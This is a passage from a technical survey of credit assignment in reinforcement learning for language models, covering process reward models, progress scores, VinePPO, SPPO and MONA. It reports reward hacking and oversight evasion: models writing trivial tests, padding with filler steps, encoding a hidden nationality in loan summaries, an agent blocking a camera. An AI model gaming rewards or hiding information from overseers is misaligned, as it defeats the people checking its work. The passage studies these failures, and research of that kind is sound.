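The same DPO scorer also became much worse at solving problems, with its test accuracy falling from 45.2 to 25.8 percent. The weakest scorer in the comparison, trained with a loss called KTO, improved slightly to 46.6 percent. An exact optimum for correctness could not do worse on average than its reference model, because staying at the reference would then be better. The DPO scores thus contained useful information about outcomes, but the model's own token choices had become less sensitive to them.

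*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, calls DPO's token credit "theoretically elegant but hard to extract". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) inserts blank lines between steps for most of the scorers it compares, but not for the implicit one, because the extra tokens would change the probabilities used to compute its scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the sum over a whole response, while use relies on the sums over prefixes. As with the single comparison in the miniature, many different splits can fit the same total.

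The split also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward in a DPO run. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20 percent at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top 20 percent. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says that token scores from such models have high variance and often generalize poorly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports similar problems with PRIME, which trains an implicit scorer together with the policy. It found that scoring whole steps worked better than scoring tokens in multi-turn tasks.

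## Derivation: rewards for intermediate steps

PPO, GRPO and DPO usually start from a judgment of a complete response. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the response, often one line of a worked solution. DPO's implicit step scores are a by-product of judging whole responses, but most PRMs learn from labels on the steps themselves. These labels can measure whether a step is correct, how likely the response is to succeed from there, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The type of label determines a score's horizon, or how far past the step it predicts. The horizon of the training signal also depends on how the trainer combines the scores into token weights.

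### Is the step correct?

Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 had people read solutions to mathematics problems and label the steps. Lightman's annotators used three labels: good, neutral and bad. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found that reducing these to two made little difference. With yₖ = 1 for a good step, yₖ = 0 for a bad one, and rₖ for the model's predicted probability that step k is good, the training loss is

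L = −Σₖ [yₖ · log rₖ + (1 − yₖ) · log(1 − rₖ)]

A correctness label depends only on the problem and the text up to the end of the step. Suppose A and B in the miniature example are two valid ways to begin a solution, such as an equation and a diagram. An annotator would mark both as correct, even though the model succeeds 80 percent of the time after A and 20 percent after B. A correctness label can also penalize a useful step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

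Training on these labels can still favour A if the trainer credits each token with its own score plus the scores of all later tokens. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the expected return is 1 + 0.8 for A and 1 + 0.2 for B, because a correct second token is more likely after A. A and B both score 1 themselves, so the preference for A comes from the second token's score.

### How likely is success from here?

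Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer, which they could measure automatically. They cut a solution after the step, had a language model called the completer write N completions from that point, and compared the final answers with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

soft label = number of correct completions / N

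hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0

They used eight completions from a 7-billion-parameter completer, and labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

The soft label estimates the step's Q-value, with the completer as the policy. If the completer behaves like the miniature's policy, the soft labels average 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The hard label estimates the chance of at least one success in N attempts, which is 1 − (1 − Q)^N. With N = 8, it averages over 0.999 for A and 0.83 for B, so B looks nearly as good as A. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because a language model can predict them by choosing between two special tokens.

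Both labels have a horizon that extends to the final answer. But the completer produces the outcomes, so a step that helps the completer may not help the model being trained. A completion that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also counts as a success.

Wang and colleagues used their PRM in PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. PPO with a reward model that scored only the finished solution reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent. For a Llama 2 model of the same size, step rewards outperformed finished-solution rewards by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH.

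### How much did the step change the chance of success?

A step can have a high continuation estimate without contributing anything. If the model already had an 80 percent chance of success and then restates the question, that step still scores 0.8. Setlur and colleagues give an example from beam search over partial solutions, where ranking by Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it followed a promising prefix, and discards one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a weaker prefix.

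They recommend scoring the change instead, which they call progress:

A^μ(sₕ, aₕ) = Q^μ(sₕ, aₕ) − V^μ(sₕ)

Here aₕ is step h, sₕ is the text before it, and μ is the prover, the policy that completes the solution. If the prover is the miniature's own policy, progress equals the ordinary advantage, which is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B.

To get these scores, Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions, then sampled 20 completions from each prefix of those solutions. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on over 300,000 prefixes to predict the resulting estimates of Q. A step's progress is the model's prediction after the step minus its prediction before it.

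The choice of prover matters because a very strong one succeeds from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so neither can tell good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues therefore suggest best-of-K provers, which make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If the original policy succeeds with probability Q, a best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, the same formula as for the average hard label. The table compares the average labels for A and B:

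| Label | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, if both are valid | 1 | 1 |
| Soft continuation label | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hard continuation label, 8 completions | over 0.999 | 0.83 |
| Progress, own policy as prover | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Progress, best-of-4 prover | +0.06 | −0.35 |
| Progress, best-of-32 prover | 0.00 | −0.001 |

A best-of-32 prover can hardly distinguish A from B on this fairly easy question, but it can help on a hard one. If the policy succeeds 2 percent of the time after one step and 0.5 percent after another, best-of-32 widens the gap in success rates from 1.5 to 33 percentage points.

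*From Reasoning to Agentic* makes the related point that credit in general depends on what you compare an action with and on the policy that acts after it. In the miniature example, A is worth 0.3 more than the policy's average choice but 0.6 more than B.

### From step scores to token weights

The usual approach is to give the step's score to its last token and zero to the others, then compute each token's return-to-go. *DeepSeekMath* does this in its version of GRPO with process supervision. The trainer first normalizes the scores as GRPO normalizes rewards, but using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. The weight of token t is

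Âₜ = Σⱼ r̃ⱼ (sum over all steps j that end at or after token t)

where r̃ⱼ is the normalized score of step j. Every token in a step therefore gets that step's score plus the scores of all later steps.

A trainer can also spread a step's score over its tokens. Ye and colleagues do this for translation, dividing each step's reward by its number of tokens so that longer steps don't earn more just for their length. But if the trainer then sums the rewards from each token onwards, tokens early in a step get more credit than tokens at its end. For example, a reward of 0.3 spread over three tokens adds 0.3 to the return-to-go of the first, 0.2 to that of the second and 0.1 to that of the third. The third token gets only a third of the credit it would get if the whole reward were placed on it, even if it was the one that mattered.

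### Adding up raw scores rewards extra steps

Suppose the model in the miniature can also write a filler step F that restates the question and leaves the chance of success unchanged. If each step is scored by its continuation estimate, "A c" gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, while the wrong answer "F F F A d" gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.3, so a model trained to maximize the sum would learn to write filler. With progress scores, each F scores 0, and the totals are +0.5 for "A c" and −0.5 for "F F F A d".

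Subtracting the group's mean score, as in GRPO, only partly solves this. If the mean is 0.5 and we ignore the division by the standard deviation, each filler step after A adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the weights of the tokens before it, and each filler step after B subtracts 0.3. Training therefore rewards the model for padding solutions that are going well and cutting short those that are going badly.

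*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training with a PRM that scores correctness. A solution to a geometry problem had nine steps. The first three laid out an approach, and the other six carried it out with mistakes. The PRM gave high scores to the first three steps and negative scores to the wrong ones. With summed scores, the first step had a weight of +2.54 and the seventh −1.24. The update therefore encouraged planning and discouraged solving, even though the final answer was wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to write only the planning steps.

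Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they added the prover's Q-value, instead of its advantage, to the outcome reward. In several of their examples, the model began its solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The cause is slightly different, because they weighted each step by its own Q-value and did not add the prover's scores for later steps. Q^μ and A^μ then differ only by V^μ, which depends only on the prefix and so drops out of the average gradient. The prover's positive score for a useless step should therefore cancel over enough samples. They attribute the failure to noise and to a local optimum that the model did not escape.

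### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one error can ruin the answer. Cheng and colleagues bring this rule into training and maximize the expected minimum of the step scores. If w is the worst step in a response, they define the return from step k as

Gₖ = min(rₖ, …, rₙ) for k ≤ w

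Gₖ = 0 for k > w

Tokens up to the end of the worst step thus get its score in full, while later tokens get nothing. To implement this without changing the rest of the training code, they replace each score with

rₖ* = rₖ · exp(−rₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and add up the new scores as usual. As the temperature T approaches zero, the fraction approaches 1 for the worst step and 0 for all others, so the sum from step k to the end approaches Gₖ. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in training.

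In the geometry example, which they computed with T = 1, this makes every weight negative, ranging from −0.05 to −0.32, with the strongest penalty on the fifth step, the first wrong one. The return can no longer grow with the number of steps, which removes the incentive for padding. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates, while training with the minimum stayed stable for much longer.

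The derivation has a gap, however. A step after the worst one still affects the objective, because an even worse step in its place would lower the minimum, but Cheng and colleagues say that such steps do not contribute. Suppose the scores are continuation estimates and T is close to zero. In "A c", the scores are 0.8 and 1, so A is the worst step and c gets a return of 0. In "A d", the scores are 0.8 and 0, so d is the worst step and also gets a return of 0. The returns do not favor c over d, although the minimum is 0.8 with c and 0 with d. The method works better when wrong steps have negative scores, as they do with Cheng and colleagues' PRM. If d scored −1, its return would be −1, while c's would still be 0.

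The baseline can make the total reward depend on the number of steps again. With the minimum rule, a ten-step solution and a two-step solution with the same worst step have roughly the same total. If the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.1 for each step, a total of 0.6 becomes −0.4 for the longer solution and +0.4 for the shorter one. Cheng and colleagues tried such a baseline, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. They switched to subtracting a single baseline from each token's return.

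They also found that models trained only on PRM scores eventually learned to write "Thank you." or nothing. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark can score well even when it is the entire answer. Taking the minimum score across steps doesn't help, because the remark is the only step. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems reduced the reward hacking.

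### Why differences in value leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 which bonuses a trainer can add to a reward without changing the policy that maximizes it. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. In text, where γ = 1, the bonus for moving from prefix sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential is zero at the end of every response, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. Every policy's expected reward then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, even if Φ is a poor estimate of the chance of success. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form, apart from a constant adjustment when γ = 1, changes the best policy in some environment.

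Progress scores have this form, with the prover's value as the potential. To see what they do to an update, add the bonuses to a final reward R. The return-to-go of token t becomes

R + Φ(end) − Φ(sₜ) = R − Φ(sₜ)

This is PPO's weight at λ = 1, with Φ in place of the critic's prediction. Since Φ(sₜ) depends only on the prefix, it drops out of the average gradient. Progress scores summed from each token to the end of the response can therefore reduce noise and speed up learning, but they cannot change the average direction of the update.

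The condition on the final potential matters. Ye and colleagues use the log-probability that a frozen model gives to a reference translation after reading the first k reasoning steps:

φₖ = log π_ref(reference translation | source text, steps 1 to k)

The reward for step k is φₖ − φₖ₋₁, so the rewards from step k through the last step, K, add up to φ_K − φₖ₋₁. When step k begins, φₖ₋₁ is already fixed and acts as a baseline, but φ_K depends on the reasoning the model has yet to write. At the start of each step, the process reward therefore has the same average effect as a single extra reward of φ_K, which measures how predictable the finished reasoning makes the reference translation. This extra reward can change which policy is best, and Ye and colleagues intend it to, because they want reasoning that supports the translation.

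Setlur and colleagues get around the cancellation in a different way. They weight each step by

Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) + α · A^μ(sₕ, aₕ)

where π is the policy in training and α sets the importance of the prover. The first term covers the whole future, but the second counts only the progress made in the current step. If they also added the progress of later steps, the prover would drop out of the average gradient. The one-step horizon is therefore what allows the prover to influence the direction of training.

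Using the policy as its own prover brings no such benefit. The weight becomes Q^π + α · A^π, which has the same average effect as (1 + α) · A^π. Setlur and colleagues call this identical to training on outcomes alone, but the average update is 1 + α times as large, though in the same direction. Their argument also assumes exact advantages. If the trainer has to estimate them, better estimates could still reduce noise.

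With a different prover, the update may favour steps that work better for the prover than for the policy. Suppose a prover writes A and B equally often but writes c 10 percent of the time after A and 70 percent after B. A's progress score is then −0.3, while its advantage under the policy is +0.3. At α = 1 the two cancel. At α = 3, which Setlur and colleagues used for one of their models, A gets −0.6, so the update makes A less likely even though this policy succeeds more often after A than after B.

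Setlur and colleagues account for this conflict in a bound on how much one idealized update improves the policy. Up to constants, at α = 1 the guaranteed improvement is the average over prefixes of

Var(A^μ) + E[A^μ · A^π]

where the variance and average run over the policy's possible next steps. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes between those steps, and the second term is negative when it ranks them in the wrong order. For the first token in this example, the bound is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A good prover therefore need not be stronger than the policy, and a weaker one proved best in some of their experiments.

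### MONA: the overseer supplies the foresight

All the methods above let later outcomes influence a step's reward or its return-to-go. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) blocks this influence to address multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several actions that together earn a high reward for something its designers did not want. People cannot penalize such a strategy if they cannot recognize it, but when an early action gets no credit for the later reward, training does not encourage the model to set the strategy up.

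MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of maximizing the return-to-go, the model learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later without seeing what actually happens. An action in MONA is usually a complete turn of a conversation. Every token in a turn can still get credit for the reward of that turn, but no token gets credit for the rewards of later turns.

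In the miniature, with each token as a separate action, neither A nor B has an immediate reward. If the overseer gives A an 80 percent chance of success and B a 20 percent chance, the model learns to write A. If the overseer rates them equally, the model does not learn to prefer A, however often c follows it. As with on-policy distillation, the signal can contain foresight even though its horizon is one action, but that foresight has to come from the scorer.

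Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both in the main comparisons. The first two environments had two turns each and used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less training reward and wrote better code. This pattern held across ten random seeds. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement, and they believe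 this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the loan task, the model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but stressed how little money an English applicant with identical finances had left over. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

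The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both in for a double reward. With a horizon of one action and accurate approval, it pushed in a single block and finished. As the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it could still do so without cheating over a range of horizons.

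A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but did not settle on any, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

The most relevant test for process rewards replaced the overseer's prediction with a continuation estimate. In the loan task, a frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, even though it got no credit for its own later decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must not depend on what happens after an action, which rules out automatic labels like those of Math-Shepherd. In the miniature, a continuation estimate credits A because c tends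 to follow and earns a reward, even if c earns it by deceiving the grader. An overseer who predicts the consequences would credit A only if they saw some reason to think it useful.

This protection also prevents the model from learning a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it. They show that MONA can find the best policy if the approval equals the true value under an optimal policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value under the expert's policy. But both results assume that the overseer knows those values exactly. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable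 ones.

The MONA paper also describes several ways the method can fail. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single action, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and returns hard-coded answers. It also doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. Shorter actions are easier to judge, but nobody knows how short they would need to be for a very capable model. Delegating the approval to better forecasters creates another risk. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying that it came from cheating.

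A more basic objection is that the model may have acquired long-term goals in pretraining or in other training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an action's training objective gives no incentive to control later states or rewards, but this doesn't show that the trained network lacks such goals. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically might still learn to pursue goals over many steps.

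## Experiments: is finer credit accurate, and does it train better models?

Finer credit improves a model only if the estimates for single tokens or steps are accurate, and if that accuracy still makes a difference once the trainer averages over thousands of responses. A broadcast advantage already gives the right update on average, so better estimates may only speed up learning, unless the method also changes the objective.

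### Checking a critic against sampled completions

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of PPO's critic with continuation estimates. They trained two models, DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion), on GSM8K and MATH problems. After each reasoning step, they sampled 256 completions and treated the share that were correct as the true value of the prefix. This share has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

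For the larger model on MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, while estimates from only nine completions were off by 0.03. If the model succeeded half the time from a given prefix, an estimate from nine completions would be off by about 0.14 on average. The model must therefore have almost always succeeded or almost always failed from most prefixes.

The critic was much worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the critic did little better than random guessing, which would be right about one time in five. Estimates from completions identified the best step with high accuracy throughout.

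By the usual measure, this critic was well trained, since it explained between 70 and 90 percent of the variance in the true values. But such a critic can separate easy problems from hard ones and still be nearly useless for choosing between two next steps. Suppose half of all prefixes have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. A critic that explains 80 percent of that variance leaves 0.05 unexplained, so its typical error is about 0.22. Most steps in the study changed the chance of success by much less than that.

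The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorized the early steps, which are similar across responses, and generalized poorly to the more varied later ones.

### When a continuation estimate measures a cause

A continuation estimate can compare what follows a token with what follows an alternative. *From Reasoning to Agentic* sets out when this comparison identifies the token's causal effect. The experimenter has to restore the state just before the choice, then run both the original token and an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. Both branches must use the same model, grader and rules for sampling from there on. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of

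Δ = E[ R(original token) − R(alternative) ]

If the policy generates both the alternative token and the rest of the response, Δ is the token's advantage. Critics, PRMs and language models used as judges only predict a token's effect, so the survey recommends checking their predictions against real continuations.

When a model writes a single response, the text before a token is nearly the whole state. For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes files, web pages and other things that may not appear in its transcript. The survey gives a small example of how this missing information can make any analysis of transcripts fail. A hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, but the transcript before the action is always the same and the reward is always 1.

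Now suppose that whenever the agent took the first action, the second would have earned 0, and whenever it took the second, the first would also have earned 1. The first action is then better by 0.5 on average, but if the two actions swap roles, it is worse by 0.5. The transcripts and rewards are the same in both cases, so the sign of the credit can't be determined from any amount of this kind of data.

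### Numerical noise in restored prefixes

Most studies, including *VinePPO*, resume from a prefix by feeding the text back in as a new prompt. This restores the model's state only approximately, because the model recomputes the keys and values it had stored while writing, and the hardware adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly.

In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much credit estimates change when a model continues from re-fed text instead of its stored state. The experiments used three models on GSM8K problems, at tokens where the model's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. For each token, Matteson compared completions after the chosen token with completions after the best alternative, usually four of each. Matteson ran every comparison twice from the stored state and once from the re-fed text, with the same random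 seeds.

In the main test, with 636 estimates, repeating the run from the stored state changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 15.1 percent of cases, and re-feeding the text changed it in 33.8 percent. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Credit switched between positive and negative in only 1.1 percent of cases with repetition and 3.9 percent with re-feeding. Across six configurations, re-feeding caused 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than repetition, or 7 to 21 points more when Matteson counted only tokens with nonzero credit in the first run. All disagreement disappeared with software that performs the arithmetic in the same order regardless of how requests are grouped.

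Re-feeding did not measurably raise or lower the estimates on average, so it should do little harm to training methods that average over many tokens. It does more harm to studies that pick out "critical" tokens. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 or at most -0.5. Of all the tokens that appeared in either of two selections, 84 percent appeared in both for repeated runs, and 68 percent did after re-feeding. For the model Phi-4-mini, the figures were 63 and 34 percent.

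Much of this instability probably comes from using so few completions. Once a rounding difference changes one sampled token, the rest of the completion can diverge, much as if it had been sampled with a new random seed. A study that draws fresh completions has this sampling error no matter how it restores the prefix. With four completions for each option and a success rate of one half, the standard error of the difference is 0.35, so a cutoff of 0.5 will often select tokens by chance.

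### A success rate is a poor label for correctness

A continuation estimate can be accurate about the chance of success and still mislabel a step, because the model completing the solution may recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, or make a mistake after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that PRMs trained on continuation labels were worse at locating errors than PRMs trained on judgments by people or by a strong language model.

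These errors matter if the trainer wants to reward correct reasoning, but they do not affect a method that needs only the policy's own success rate.

### Replacing the critic with completions

VinePPO estimates the value at each step boundary from K completions, normally nine, and otherwise works like PPO. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage as its weight. The policy does not train on these completions.

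In one algebra problem, the model had an estimated 40 percent chance of success both at the start and after its first step. The second step multiplied out a product of complex numbers and raised the chance to 100 percent. VinePPO gives this step an advantage of +0.6 and all the others zero. With a broadcast advantage and a baseline of 0.4, every token in the solution would get +0.6.

In another example, the problem is to find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model should solve f(x) = 4, but it sets out to find f(4) instead. VinePPO puts the large negative advantage on the words that state this plan, before the model makes any calculation error.

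Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with several other methods, all starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Method | 1.1B, GSM8K | 1.1B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
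| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO beat PPO in all four settings, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. This comparison is fairly clean because the researchers tuned the hyperparameters for PPO and used them unchanged for VinePPO. For GRPO and RLOO, they kept PPO's other hyperparameters and tuned only the KL coefficient, choosing a value 30 times PPO's. The gap between PPO and GRPO therefore can't be attributed to the critic alone.

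VinePPO's extra completions make each training step slower than PPO's. On MATH, a step took 380 seconds instead of 80 for the small model and 583 instead of 312 for the large one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in fewer steps. The large model needed 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time, which is consistent with the step times. For the small model, the paper reports nine times fewer steps and three times less time. Given the step times, nine times fewer steps would make training only about 1.9 times faster, so the reported threefold speedup is harder to explain.

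All methods trained on the same number of responses, 64 per question, but this count leaves out VinePPO's completions. For a response with ten steps, nine completions per step add about 90 partial responses, roughly as much text as 45 full ones. The same computation would have allowed GRPO to use groups much larger than eight responses, but the published runs do not show how well it would have done.

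### Faster learning or a different model?

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to its inaccurate and biased critic. But they ran PPO with λ = 1, where the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, so its errors don't change the average gradient. VinePPO's estimates are also correct on average. Apart from the effects of clipping and normalization, the two methods therefore follow the same average gradient, and the critic could have hurt PPO mainly by making its updates noisier.

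The experiment with different numbers of completions supports this reading. An estimate from one completion per step is as unbiased as an estimate from nine, but noisier. On MATH, the small model reached 19.9 percent with one completion, 21.2 with three and 23.0 with nine. On GSM8K, it reached 50.1, 51.9 and 53.4 percent, and one completion did no better than PPO's critic.

VinePPO's advantage estimate gets less noisy with more completions. If a step makes no difference and the model succeeds half the time from that point, one completion before the step and one after give an estimated advantage with a standard deviation of 0.71. That is worse than the 0.5 of a broadcast advantage with a baseline of 0.5. With nine completions before and nine after, the standard deviation falls to 0.24. Once success or failure is certain, VinePPO's estimate has no noise, while a broadcast advantage still gives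 the remaining tokens full weight.

The results suggest that VinePPO's less noisy credit estimates do more than speed up learning. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO's models did better on the test problems than PPO's. They also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. One reason may be that VinePPO leaves steps with zero estimated advantage out of the update, whereas noisy advantage estimates keep changing the probabilities of tokens that had no effect on the outcome. Those changes average out over unlimited samples, but a real run reuses a few thousand problems for a limited number of steps.

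Two methods can therefore share an optimum in theory and still produce different models in practice. The runs were limited to about eight passes through the data, so they don't show that VinePPO would still win if each method trained until it stopped improving. Each score averages 16 rounds of evaluation, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The paper reports no repeated training runs, though PPO and VinePPO ranked in the same order in four settings, which makes a fluke less likely.

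Kazemnejad and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures during the first third of training. PPO did not benefit, and at a temperature of 1 its training diverged. More varied responses differ more from the text the critic was trained to score, so its errors should add the most noise at high temperatures.

### One advantage for the whole response

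*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives every token in a response the same credit. It trains a critic that takes only the prompt as input and predicts V(prompt), the chance of a correct answer. Every token then gets the weight R − V(prompt), where R is 1 or 0. This is a broadcast advantage like GRPO's, but the baseline is learned instead of averaged over a group, so training needs only one response per prompt.

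They trained two reasoning models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. PPO used λ = 1, and GRPO used groups of eight. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| ReMax | 46.74 | 57.09 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

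ReMax also gives the whole response one advantage. The 7-billion-parameter SPPO run reached its best scores after about 22 hours, and the paper reports a 5.9-fold speedup over GRPO. That speedup is plausible because SPPO generates one response per prompt and GRPO generates eight.

SPPO's lead in accuracy is less convincing. The average weights five test sets equally, even though one of them, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems. SPPO beat GRPO on that set by 4.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.8 points at 7 billion. Those gains account for most of its average lead with the smaller model and all of it with the larger one. On the other four sets together, the two methods are nearly tied, with GRPO slightly ahead at 7 billion.

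At λ = 1, PPO does not have the biased credit over long responses that Wang and colleagues blame for its poor results. Apart from clipping and normalization, its average gradient is then the same as SPPO's, because the two methods differ only in their baselines. Something else made PPO unstable, and noise from a poor critic is a likely cause.

Their main evidence against the critic is what they call the tail effect, in which its predictions for correct and incorrect responses separate only near the end. They conclude that the critic assigns credit by position rather than contribution. But a perfect critic would also separate the responses late if the model could still succeed or fail until then. They treat vanishing advantages after the answer is settled as a defect, but the remaining tokens should have no advantage by then. Estimating the success rate by sampling continuations from the same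 prefixes would show whether the critic was late or the outcome was still open.

SPPO's critic is far from accurate. Over 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the model's actual success rate. It predicted about 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. When every response to a problem fails, GRPO gives each token a weight of zero. SPPO gives each token about −0.5, which cancels on average but adds noise. SPPO still kept up with GRPO, which suggests that training can tolerate quite a lot of noise when it is easy to collect more responses.

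A smaller critic with 1.5 billion parameters also worked. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 58.56 percent, and peak memory use fell from 91.5 to 78.7 percent of available memory.

Wang and colleagues also compared PPO and SPPO on five classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with a single success-or-failure reward at the end. SPPO matched or beat PPO on all five. On two long tasks, PPO hardly learned. PPO's difficulties therefore also occur outside language models and the software used to train them.

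### Repairing the critic for long solutions

PPO beat GRPO by 0.3 to 6.4 points in *VinePPO* but lost to it by 3.0 and 1.0 points in *SPPO*. The studies used different models, and *VinePPO* limited responses to 1,024 tokens, whereas the *SPPO* models write long chains of reasoning. Tuning may also matter, because *VinePPO* searched for good PPO settings, while *SPPO* mostly used the settings its software library recommended.

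VC-PPO, a method for long reasoning, uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, and also changes the critic's initial training. A critic initialized from a reward model has not been trained to score unfinished responses, so its early predictions are systematically wrong. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy before updating the policy.

VAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance, adds several further changes. One makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

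λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

The weights in GAE add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), so this formula keeps their reach at about 5 percent of the response's length. A 1,000-token response gets a λ of 0.98 and a reach of about 50 tokens, while a 10,000-token response gets a λ of 0.998 and a reach of about 500.

On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5 percent when trained with plain PPO and 60 percent with VAPO. VAPO's score fell to 11 percent without training the critic in advance, 33 percent without separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, and 45 percent without the length adjustment. DAPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, had scored 50 percent with the same base model. VAPO also borrows DAPO's clipping rule and adds supervised training on correct answers, so its lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit. The ablations do show that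 a badly prepared critic can ruin an otherwise successful run.

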